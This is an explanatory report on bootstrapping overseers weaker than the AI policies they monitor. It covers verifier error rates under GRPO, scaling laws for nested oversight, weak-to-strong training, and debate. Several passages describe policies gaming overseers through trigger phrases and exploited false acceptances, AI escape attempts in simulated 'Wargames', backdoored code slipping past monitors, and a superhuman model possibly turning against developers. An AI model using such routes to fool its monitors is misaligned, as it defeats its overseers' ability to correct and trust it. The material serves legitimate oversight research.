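# Bootstrapping monitors for AI models that start out more capable than their overseers

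## What it means for an overseer to start behind

An overseer is an AI model that scores, checks or flags the outputs of another AI model, called the policy, which writes answers or takes actions. During training, the policy can learn from the overseer's scores. Once the policy is in use, an overseer can detect bad outputs and block them. People can do either job, but a training run produces far more text than any staff could read, so a model usually does it.

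The overseer is often weaker than the model it monitors. Sometimes this is because a small overseer is cheap to run. Sometimes it is because the stronger model can't be trusted to oversee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an open problem how people and relatively trusted weaker systems can together monitor smarter systems that nobody has grounds to trust. In other cases, the overseer is a copy of the model it monitors, with the same raw ability but no practice at judging. Research on such cases is called scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as the search for reliable supervision of systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. Scalable oversight protocols have made progress in limited settings, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*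 (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model acts, the result is given a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In a language model, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is choosing the next token (a word or part of one). A rule for picking an action in each situation is called a policy. The policy learns from the score and needs no correct answer to copy, so training treats whatever scores well as correct.

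One popular recipe, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs as follows. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The overseer gives each answer a 1 or a 0. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage,

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and shifts the policy towards answers with a positive advantage and away from the others. Nothing in this arithmetic depends on whether an answer deserved its 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, point out the consequence: GRPO amplifies whatever the overseer passes, mistakes included.

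The safest source for the 1s and 0s is ground truth, meaning labels that come from something independent of both models, such as tests or known answers. Many tasks, such as writing a research proposal, have no ground truth, so a model has to judge the work. Answer keys can also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a count in which wrong reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

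### Kinds of overseer

| Kind | What it puts out | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A verdict on whether an answer or proof is correct | Answers, or single steps, with labels of right and wrong |
| Reward model | A number for how good an answer is | People's choices between answers |
| Monitor | A flag on a bad output or action | Examples of good and bad behaviour, or nothing beyond a prompt |
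| Critique model | A written account of the faults in an answer | Written critiques, from people or from other models |
| Value critic | A forecast of the reward the policy will go on to get | The rewards that the policy's own attempts earned |
| Discriminator | The probability that a sample is real data | Real samples mixed with a generator's fakes |

Verifiers, critique models and reward models overlap. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates verifiers that output only a score from generative verifiers, which write text before or along with the verdict and so are already partly critique models. Some verifiers look only at the final answer, and others grade every step. Collecting labels for steps is so laborious that researchers often automate it. A model tries several times to finish the solution from a given step,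 and the step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. The reward model is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the first model against the reward model.

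Unlike the others, a value critic forecasts reward instead of judging answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a reward model stays fixed during the run to provide a stable target, whereas a value critic has to keep learning because the reward that the policy can expect changes as the policy does. If the reward model overrates flattery, a perfect value critic will correctly forecast high reward for flattering answers. Evidence from value critics is therefore relevant to how fast a second network can catch up with a changing policy, but hardly relevant to whether a judge's verdicts are sound.

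Discriminators come from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce outputs, such as images, that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Labeling these images takes no effort, because whoever runs the experiment knows which ones the generator made. Labels for overseeing language models are rarely this easy to get, because someone has to find out which answers are wrong.

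### Capability gap and cold start

A capability gap is how much weaker the overseer is than the policy at the task, whether because of size, pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general text) or skill. A first-year student refereeing a research paper has a capability gap that a month of practice with referee forms will not remove. A cold start is the period before an overseer has learned its judging task, whatever its underlying ability. For example, a professor who has never graded an exam has a cold start.

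In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that shows both deficits, though they ran it for another purpose. They trained one copy of each of three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model to solve mathematics problems, and another copy to judge its own solutions, with labels from an answer key. After 1,000 training steps, they then tested every copy on judging solutions by a different model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had started at 45.6% correct verdicts, slightly worse than a coin toss. Practice at judging raised that to 62.3%. The same practice raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 64.5% to 69.5%, so the gap between the two shrank from 19 points to 7. More than half of the original gap therefore came from a cold start, and the remaining 7 points are closer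 to a real difference in capability, at least at this amount of training.

Practice at solving problems was not a reliable substitute for practice at judging. It did not change the smallest model's judging, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse, from 59.8% to 55.2%. Only the largest model improved, by 4.4 points, nearly as much as it did from practice at judging.

Labels and training time can fix a cold start. The developer can give the overseer a warm-up by training it alone before the policy gets any updates against it. *EVPO* (2026), for instance, froze the policy for 200 steps while its value critic trained. The alternative is co-training, which updates the overseer and the policy in the same run, either together or in turns. Without a warm-up, the policy's early updates then depend on an overseer that has not yet learned its task. *T1* (2026) gives an idea of how poor that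 early feedback can be. It scores value critics by explained variance, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A critic with a cold start began at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of 58 logged steps, while one with a warm-up never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also differed in their rewards and training tasks, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the warm-up.

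More labels may never close a capability gap, because a model too small to follow an argument may go on misjudging it however many labels it sees. It can help to give the overseer more computation, or to have it judge a debate in which strong models attack each other's answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both methods and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Misdiagnosing the gap wastes money, whether a developer buys a bigger overseer when a few hundred training steps would have been enough or keeps paying for labels after the overseer has stopped improving. The capability gap can also widen during a training run, since the run is meant to make the policy stronger.

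### Why a weaker checker has a chance

Oversight from behind would be close to hopeless if judging an answer always took as much ability as producing it. Often it takes less. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, and multiplying them together to check is trivial. The generation-verification gap is the margin by which checking an answer is easier for a model than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made it measurable. A generator answers a set of questions, a verifier's scores filter or reweight the answers, and

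gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering.

A positive gap means the verifier helps. The gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank with the generator's, and it was not reliably positive when a small model checked a large one.

On some tasks, checking an answer seems to be no easier than giving one. Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly, yet filtering their own answers gained less than one point at any model size. A model that hasn't learned a fact gains nothing by looking at its answer again. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar split across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Verification helped more in mathematics and logic puzzles, and less where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

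Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and repeatedly tested whether each model could state the fact and whether it could tell the fact from a false version. Recognition consistently came before recall, but with enough exposure the gap usually closed. These results differ from those of Song and colleagues, probably partly because the two groups measured differently. Davidson's group supplied the false versions, whereas Song's models had to filter their own answers, and a model's own errors are the ones it rates as most plausible. Similarly, Lu and colleagues also found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more of the other's wrong answers the checking model passed. Facts that change are a further hazard, because when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a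 new version, the models kept confirming the old answer as well as the new one.

A check that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a given model. Checking a filled-in sudoku is far simpler than solving one, but on 4-by-4 puzzles Song and colleagues found a gain only for models with 70 billion parameters or more. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. An overseer can be less capable than the policy and still be useful, but it must be capable enough to do the check.

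The evidence from hard mathematics is mixed. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded their own solutions to frontier problems step by step, and each agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than it had got right. A model that approved every step would agree with the graders only on the steps it had got right, so these models must have rejected more bad steps than good ones. Results look worse for whole proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often accept flawed ones.

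### A worked example

Suppose the policy gives 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong, and the overseer rewards every answer it passes. If it passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it rewards 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so a third of the rewarded answers are wrong. The 30% is the overseer's false acceptance rate, the share of flawed outputs that it passes as good. This differs from the share of rewards that are undeserved, which also depends on how often the policy is right. On a harder set where only 10 of the 100 answers are right, the same overseer would reward 9 right answers and 27 wrong ones, and three quarters of the rewards would be undeserved.

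In the original case, the overseer's filtering raises accuracy by 27 points, from 40% to 67%. Suppose the policy then learns what gets past the overseer, whose weights stay the same, until 80% of its wrong answers pass. Out of every 100 answers, the overseer now rewards 36 right ones and 48 wrong ones, so 57% of the rewarded answers are wrong and filtering raises accuracy by only 3 points.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured jumps of this size. Qwen2.5-72B, judging mathematics solutions without an answer key, accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The generators are separate models, not one policy before and after training, so neither had learned to game the verifier. Weak models tend to make obvious errors, such as self-contradictions, whereas a strong model can make an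 early mistake and then reason coherently from it.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a policy trained with GRPO can still learn from such a judge. The condition depends on the judge's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. Accuracy rises if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. In the example, the difference is 0.6 at first and 0.1 later, so learning should slow down but not reverse. Experiments on Python programming with randomly flipped rewards confirmed the turning point at zero. However, runs with the same difference can still score differently. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a difference of 0.3, runs scored 14.6 when false acceptances dominated and 16.0 when false rejections dominated, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

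Random flips are also less harmful than systematic errors. A policy that has raised its pass rate on wrong answers from 30% to 80% has probably found a reliable way to fool the overseer. For example, the overseer might always pass answers that contain a certain stock phrase. If 43 of the 60 wrong answers contain it and the other 17 still pass at 30%, the overall rate is 80%, and the difference of 0.1 between the pass rates of right and wrong answers still looks safe. But an answer with the phrase always earns the reward, while a right answer without it does so only nine times in ten, so training favours the phrase over being right. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues rigged an arithmetic checker to accept wrong answers that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was the opener "Certainly",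 accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the reward was too low.

### The choices

Anyone who trains a policy against an overseer that starts behind has seven things to settle, roughly in this order:

1. How large the capability gap is, and whether one overseer can span it or the job needs several steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one.
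2. Whether debate or written critiques can lift a weak judge's verdicts.
3. Which weights the overseer should start from: the policy's own, a smaller relative's or those of an unrelated model.
4. Whether to use distillation, which means training the overseer on the outputs of another model, or of several, and which models to learn from.
5. How long a warm-up the overseer needs, and how fast it should learn relative to the policy after that.
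6. Which side commits first, so that the other can respond to a fixed opponent.
7. When to update the overseer as the policy improves, and where the new labels will come from.

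## Measuring the gap and choosing between one step and several

A single overseer may be enough if strong policies are not much harder to oversee than weak ones. If they are much harder, a developer may do better with a series of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger successor. The choice depends on how much general ability helps an overseer and how much it helps a policy trying to get past one. Engels, Baek and colleagues measured both in games between language models (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025).

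### Rating the two sides

One model in each game plays the overseer, and another plays a policy that tries to defeat it. Fourteen models took part, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to an early-2025 version of GPT-4o, and almost all of them played both roles in every game. Each model has two ratings per game, one for how well it oversees and one for how well it gets past an overseer. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters:

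chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((policy's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the policy wins half of their games. One rated 100 points lower wins 36%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

General ability needs a separate measure. Engels and colleagues took it from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, which also produces Elo ratings. They expected skill at any particular game to depend on general ability in three stages. A model below some threshold cannot really play, so its game rating is flat, like that of a toddler at chess. Above the threshold, the rating rises in a straight line:

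game rating = lowest rating + slope × (general rating − threshold)

Finally the rating levels off, because there is no better way to play. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one has more general ability. A slope of 2 means that 100 more points of general ability add 200 points to the game rating, and a slope of 0 means that they add none. Engels and colleagues first tested this on a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. All three stages appeared, although some of the weaker models deviated from the line.

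Two numbers therefore describe the capability gap. The general gap is the policy's Chatbot Arena rating minus the overseer's. The task gap is the policy's rating at getting past an overseer minus the overseer's rating at stopping it. On a task that suits the overseer, the task gap can be much smaller than the general gap, or even negative.

### What makes a task favour the overseer

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines for four games.

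| Game | The overseer's job | What more general ability does |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers look for the one player who is secretly against them | Helps both sides, the overseers more |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault | Helps the policy a lot, the overseer very little |
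| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Helps the overseer, the policy very little |

An overseer can have a head start, meaning it tends to beat a policy of the same general ability. It can also have a steeper slope, meaning it gains more from extra ability than the policy does. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks so that the overseer has both.

In Backdoor Code, the overseer has only a head start. Even the strongest policies did not get much above a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, but the policy's slope is so much steeper than the overseer's that this lead should eventually run out. Stronger policies were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer. The steep slope may therefore reflect programming skill, and it could flatten once every policy can write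 a working backdoor.

Debate has the slopes an overseer would want. The debaters' ratings stayed flat, as expected when they argue against each other, while stronger judges did better. This pattern held on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, BoolQ, neither side improved much. Each set had only 20 questions, so the exact slopes are uncertain.

If the developer plans to use one fixed overseer, only the policy's slope matters, because the overseer's ability doesn't change. On a ladder, the overseers also get stronger, so both slopes matter.

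All of this assumes that general ability predicts how well a model oversees, which may not always be true. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) compares nine models' accuracy as safety monitors with the best accuracy the task allowed, which a 20-line program could reach. The models fell short by 30 to 49 points, and the more capable ones were not detectably better, although a sample of nine could have revealed only a large effect. Telling the models what to compare raised the average accuracy of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of their gap without any change to the models. A developer who relied on general ability would have switched to a more capable monitor instead of improving the existing one's instructions.

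### Climbing in steps

Engels and colleagues call the multi-step approach nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger policy. If the oversight succeeds, that policy counts as trusted and oversees the next one, and so on up to the target.

Let G be the general gap between the first overseer and the target policy, T the task gap between them, and n the number of equal steps. Suppose that both slopes are 1. A policy with the same general ability as the first overseer is G points below the target, so its game rating is also G points below the target's, and its lead over the overseer is T − G. This is negative if the overseer has a head start. The lowest policy on the ladder is G/n points stronger than that, which gives

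policy's lead at each step = T − G + G/n

If the overseer wins, the policy it has beaten takes over as overseer and faces a new policy another G/n points up. Both ratings have risen by the same amount, so the policy's lead is the same at every step. The ladder fails if any step fails, so the chances multiply:

chance that every step succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((T − G + G/n) / 400))]^n

If the general gap is 500 points and the task gap is 300, the overseer has a head start of 200. In a single step, the policy leads by 300 points and the overseer wins 15.1% of the time. With two steps, the policy leads by only 50 points in each, so the overseer wins 42.9% of single games and wins both 18.4% of the time. With three steps, the overseer leads by 33 points in each and wins 54.8% of single games, but it wins all three only 16.4% of the time.

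The same formula, again with a general gap of 500, gives these chances for other head starts:

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| 400 | 36.0% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 47.4% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the overseer has no head start. The overseer is then the underdog in every game, however small the steps are, and each extra step adds another game it has to win. As the head start becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10) / 400, where G is the general gap. This is about one step for every 174 points.

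The head start matters more than the number of steps. Increasing it from 200 to 400 points raises the best result from 18.4% to 49.9%, while at a head start of 200 points, using several steps instead of one improves the result by at most 3 percentage points. A developer with limited time should probably work on making the task easier to oversee before planning a long series of steps.

When the slopes differ, the steps are not equally hard. A steeper slope for the overseer makes the later steps easier, so in Mafia, Debate and Wargames the best number of steps grows with the general gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps, because at high levels of general ability policies outperform overseers of the same ability.

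The estimated success rates for the actual games are low. At a general gap of 400, even with the best number of steps, oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Wargames has the lowest rate despite its favourable slopes, so those alone are not enough. Debate reaches 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. In the blog version, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues add that success drops to about zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. Debate should be an exception, since its curve levels off near 50%.

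These percentages are more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting how often real oversight will fail. The 14 models span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so the experiments didn't cover a gap of 400. The policies were ordinary models prompted to act as adversaries, and a model whose training had made it adversarial might play differently. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames the policy only had to describe an escape, and another language model decided whether it had worked.

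Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. If all the models on a ladder share a blind spot, a fault that gets past one may get past all of them. The games measure whether an overseer catches a policy's bad behaviour, but catching it does not make the policy trustworthy. A ladder also needs a way to turn that policy into a reliable overseer.

Oversight also usually has to work more than once. Engels and colleagues note that if each use carries the same risk of permanently losing control, the chance of keeping control shrinks exponentially with each use. At a 10% risk per use, that chance is below half after seven.

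### Keeping the first overseer in charge

In 2014, before these measurements were made, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a stepwise approach for approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly. Such an agent is only as good as its overseer's ratings, so it needs a very smart overseer. Christiano proposed that a weaker agent, given a long time to think, could oversee a slightly smarter one, which could then help oversee something smarter still.

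Suppose a person called Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur. When Hugh rates one of Arthur's proposed actions, he can ask another copy of Arthur for advice. Hugh also oversees that copy, again with Arthur's help. Hugh only needs to rate a random sample of actions, because a model can be trained on those ratings to predict the rest. As Arthur learns, Hugh gets better advice and gives better ratings. Arthur then learns more from those ratings.

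The important difference from nested oversight is who makes the final judgement. In nested oversight, the first overseer judges one policy and then has to trust the models above it, whereas in Christiano's plan the first overseer, Hugh, makes the final judgement every time. This has two drawbacks. Arthur is little help until it has some training. Hugh also gets his advice from Arthur, the system he is supposed to be checking, so Arthur's mistakes can affect his ratings.

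### Weak labels for a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens when a strong model learns from a weak one's judgements. They fine-tuned a small model on ground truth and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on ground truth. The measure of success is

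performance gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (strong model trained on ground truth − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on ground truth 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied the weak model's answers would score 60% and recover none of it.

There is good reason to hope that a student model will do more than copy its teacher's labels. A large pretrained student may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do. The student and teacher may also have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines this possibility, which would explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70%.

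Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They also tried a chain, starting with the weak model, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one. Their chess chains had two model sizes between the first teacher and the final student.

| Task | Gap recovered in one step | Effect of a chain |
|---|---|---|
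| 22 language benchmarks, such as sentiment and commonsense reasoning | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling, predicting which response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | None |

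The chain helped in chess because a single step recovered a smaller share of the gap as the student grew relative to its teacher, so several short steps with good recovery rates could beat one long step. On the other tasks, the recovery rate rose or stayed about the same as the gap widened, so shorter steps offered little benefit. An easy test for developers is to compare closely matched pairs of models with distant pairs. If the close pairs recover much more of the gap, a chain is worth trying.

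Reward modelling is the closest of the three to training an overseer, and it had the worst results. One problem is that the student learns the teacher's errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the recovery rate by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires ground-truth labels.

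Changing how the student learns sometimes helped more than a chain did. Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery rate on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method depends on the accuracy of the student's own beliefs, and it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students.

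Results may also be worse with superhuman models. Today's models learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, which may make the right answers unusually easy to draw out of them. A superhuman model might also be very good at predicting what its human teachers would say, and so copy their mistakes more easily.

### Later attempts at chains

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) returned to chess puzzles with open models. The first teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter model trained directly on its labels solved 38.1%, and training through a chain of intermediate-sized models raised this to only 39.1%.

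Throwing out bad labels helped much more. A trust function, in this case a small neural network, uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether the teacher's answer is right. Training only on the labels it rated as likely correct brought the largest model to 44.1% in one step from the smallest teacher, 46.1% in one step from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and 48.2% through a chain. Training on the same number of correct labels without this selection gave 40.0%.

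The imperfect labels beat the correct ones mostly because of the choice of puzzles. When the official answers replaced the teacher's moves on the same puzzles, the largest student did only half a point worse. The selected puzzles were easier on average than the rest, and some of the moves that the dataset counted as wrong were strong alternatives.

The trust functions needed ground truth. For chess, they were trained on labelled puzzles of the same kind. In other experiments, a trust function trained on one benchmark worked on another with the same format, but performed worse when the format changed. A developer using this method to build an overseer therefore needs some reliable labels on a closely related task, even if the hardest cases have none.

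Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chains in mathematics in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. In their method, the student writes its own solutions, and each token is scored by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. The teacher is thus a kind of overseer, though its scores measure resemblance to its own behaviour, not whether the answer is correct. Only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned from ground truth. Each student then became the teacher of the next.

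In all eight chains, the final student scored lower than the same model taught directly by the smallest model. With the standard method, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 76.8% through the full chain and 77.7% directly. Differences of about a point could easily be noise in any one case, but all eight were in the same direction, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. The intermediate teachers were better at mathematics than the first one. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher from the chain scored 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the smallest model, but its 3-billion-parameter student still did worse than the one the smallest model taught directly.

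Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how useful a teacher is. In another comparison, Bao and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter student with either a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 63.6% or a partly trained 3-billion-parameter model that scored 66.0%. The student reached 77.5% with the smaller teacher and 73.8% with the larger one. This may be because a teacher's usefulness depends on how much it has learned from ground truth that the student has not, and the fully trained model had trained for ten times as many steps.

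This may also partly explain why the chains did so poorly. After the first model, no new ground truth entered them, so each student could only pass on what it had received, whereas the trust functions added outside information about which labels were right. Other factors must matter too, because the chess chains of Burns and colleagues improved a lot without any new labels.

A student may do best with a moderate number of weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues from theory that something must limit what passes from teacher to student. If the limit is too loose, the student also learns the teacher's errors, and if it is too tight, the student does not learn the task. The number of labels can act as this limit. The theory fits the results of Burns and colleagues, whose student models got worse as training went on.

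Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its teachers when the data changed. Their method, which combines several weak models and learns to give more weight to the more accurate ones, beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data. A ladder is likely to have this problem at every step, since a stronger policy produces work unlike anything the overseer learned from.

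AI agents have also searched for better ways to train the student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The best method recovered 23% of the gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% after five days of work that cost about $18,000. Burns and colleagues had usually recovered about a tenth of the gap on this type of task.

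Several of the agents' methods compared the weak labels with the strong model's initial predictions and gave less weight to labels that did not fit. This works only if those predictions are informative about the task. When Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming, one worked on both, but the other, which relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, failed on programming. A third test applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the half-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit Sonnet 4's initial predictions well enough, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

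### Combining weak-to-strong training with assisted oversight

Weak-to-strong training uses flawed labels and relies on the student to do better than them, while assisted oversight tries to improve the labels by helping the judge. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper on the 2023 experiments at OpenAI, set out eight ways to use both in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*.

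Some proposals start with assisted oversight. People could rate answers with help from AI assistants, or judge debates between models. The strongest available model would then learn to extend those judgements to new cases. Leike also suggests applying weak-to-strong training to a policy that has already learned under assisted oversight.

Weak-to-strong training can also come first. Developers could use it to train a strong policy on human demonstrations, then have that policy help people with oversight. Or they could use it to train a reward model, split a large task into pieces too simple to split further, and have the reward model judge each piece.

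The two methods can also be used for different tasks. Assisted oversight would cover the tasks people can judge with help, and weak-to-strong training would cover the rest, such as tasks where checking the work is no easier than doing it or where labels are very scarce.

Finally, developers can use assisted oversight to check weak-to-strong training, and vice versa. A developer could train the policy with assisted oversight and then score it with a reward model from weak-to-strong training. Or the developer could train the policy against such a reward model and then see whether people with AI assistance can find anything wrong with the policy's behaviour.

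Leike prefers not to rely on weak-to-strong training alone. On tasks that nobody can check, it requires a "leap of faith" that the student has learned the right thing. A superhuman model could probably tell when its developers were doing this, and that would be a natural time to turn against them. Using weak-to-strong training as a check avoids much of this risk, because the policy's training then doesn't depend on that method.

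He also made a rough guess at how far the combination could reach. The target was models with up to four orders of magnitude more effective pretraining compute than human-level ones, and he thought reaching it might take two or three rounds of assisted oversight. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and the advantage of checking over doing might cover another one or two. Assisted oversight or other methods would have to cover the remaining one or two. He had some evidence for the advantage of checking from OpenAI's work on an earlier model, where human workers' ability to evaluate answers was worth two to three orders of magnitude more compute than their ability to write them. The other figures are guesses, and compute is an imperfect measure of capability.

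Many of Leike's combinations depend on a strong reward model that learned from weak labels. His team had not yet studied how reliable such a model remains when a policy trains against it. Experiments by Bao and colleagues give some reason for concern, although their teachers were not reward models of this kind. Whenever a student's accuracy began to fall, the teacher kept giving it higher scores, and the fall was clearest with the smallest teacher.

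## Helping a weak judge with debate and critiques

A developer can sometimes make a judge more accurate without changing its weights, by giving it arguments or critiques to read. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks one. The judge may be unable to find the flaw in a strong model's argument, but an equally strong opponent might find it and point it out. Debate only works if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. An option that takes less compute is to show the judge the faults that a single critique model finds.

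Experimenters usually compare debate to the judge working alone and to consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most experiments the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat, so the unaided judge is the more important comparison.

Debate experiments also differ in why the judge is at a disadvantage. In some, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, so the judge lacks information. In others, everyone sees the same material but the judge is a weaker model, so it lacks ability. The second kind better matches the problem of overseeing a more capable model, because a judge that lacked only a document could be given the document instead of a debate.

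### Judges that lack information

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one written argument for each of two answers. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges had up to five minutes per judgement and access to the passage, and showing them the arguments as well made no significant difference.

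In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges, except for short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but there was no difference when GPT-4 did the arguing. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters should therefore make judges more accurate, while more skilled consultants should make them less accurate.

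*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern with language models. The debaters wrote up to 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A tool confirmed which quotations came from the story, so a debater could not pass off an invented quotation as real.

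| Experiment | Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People with limited time to read | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People without the story | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People without the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models without the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |

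Debate worked best when the judge could get quotations only from the debaters, so some of the gain probably came from finding evidence rather than exposing bad arguments. A model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story, compared with 76% through debate.

### Judges that lack ability

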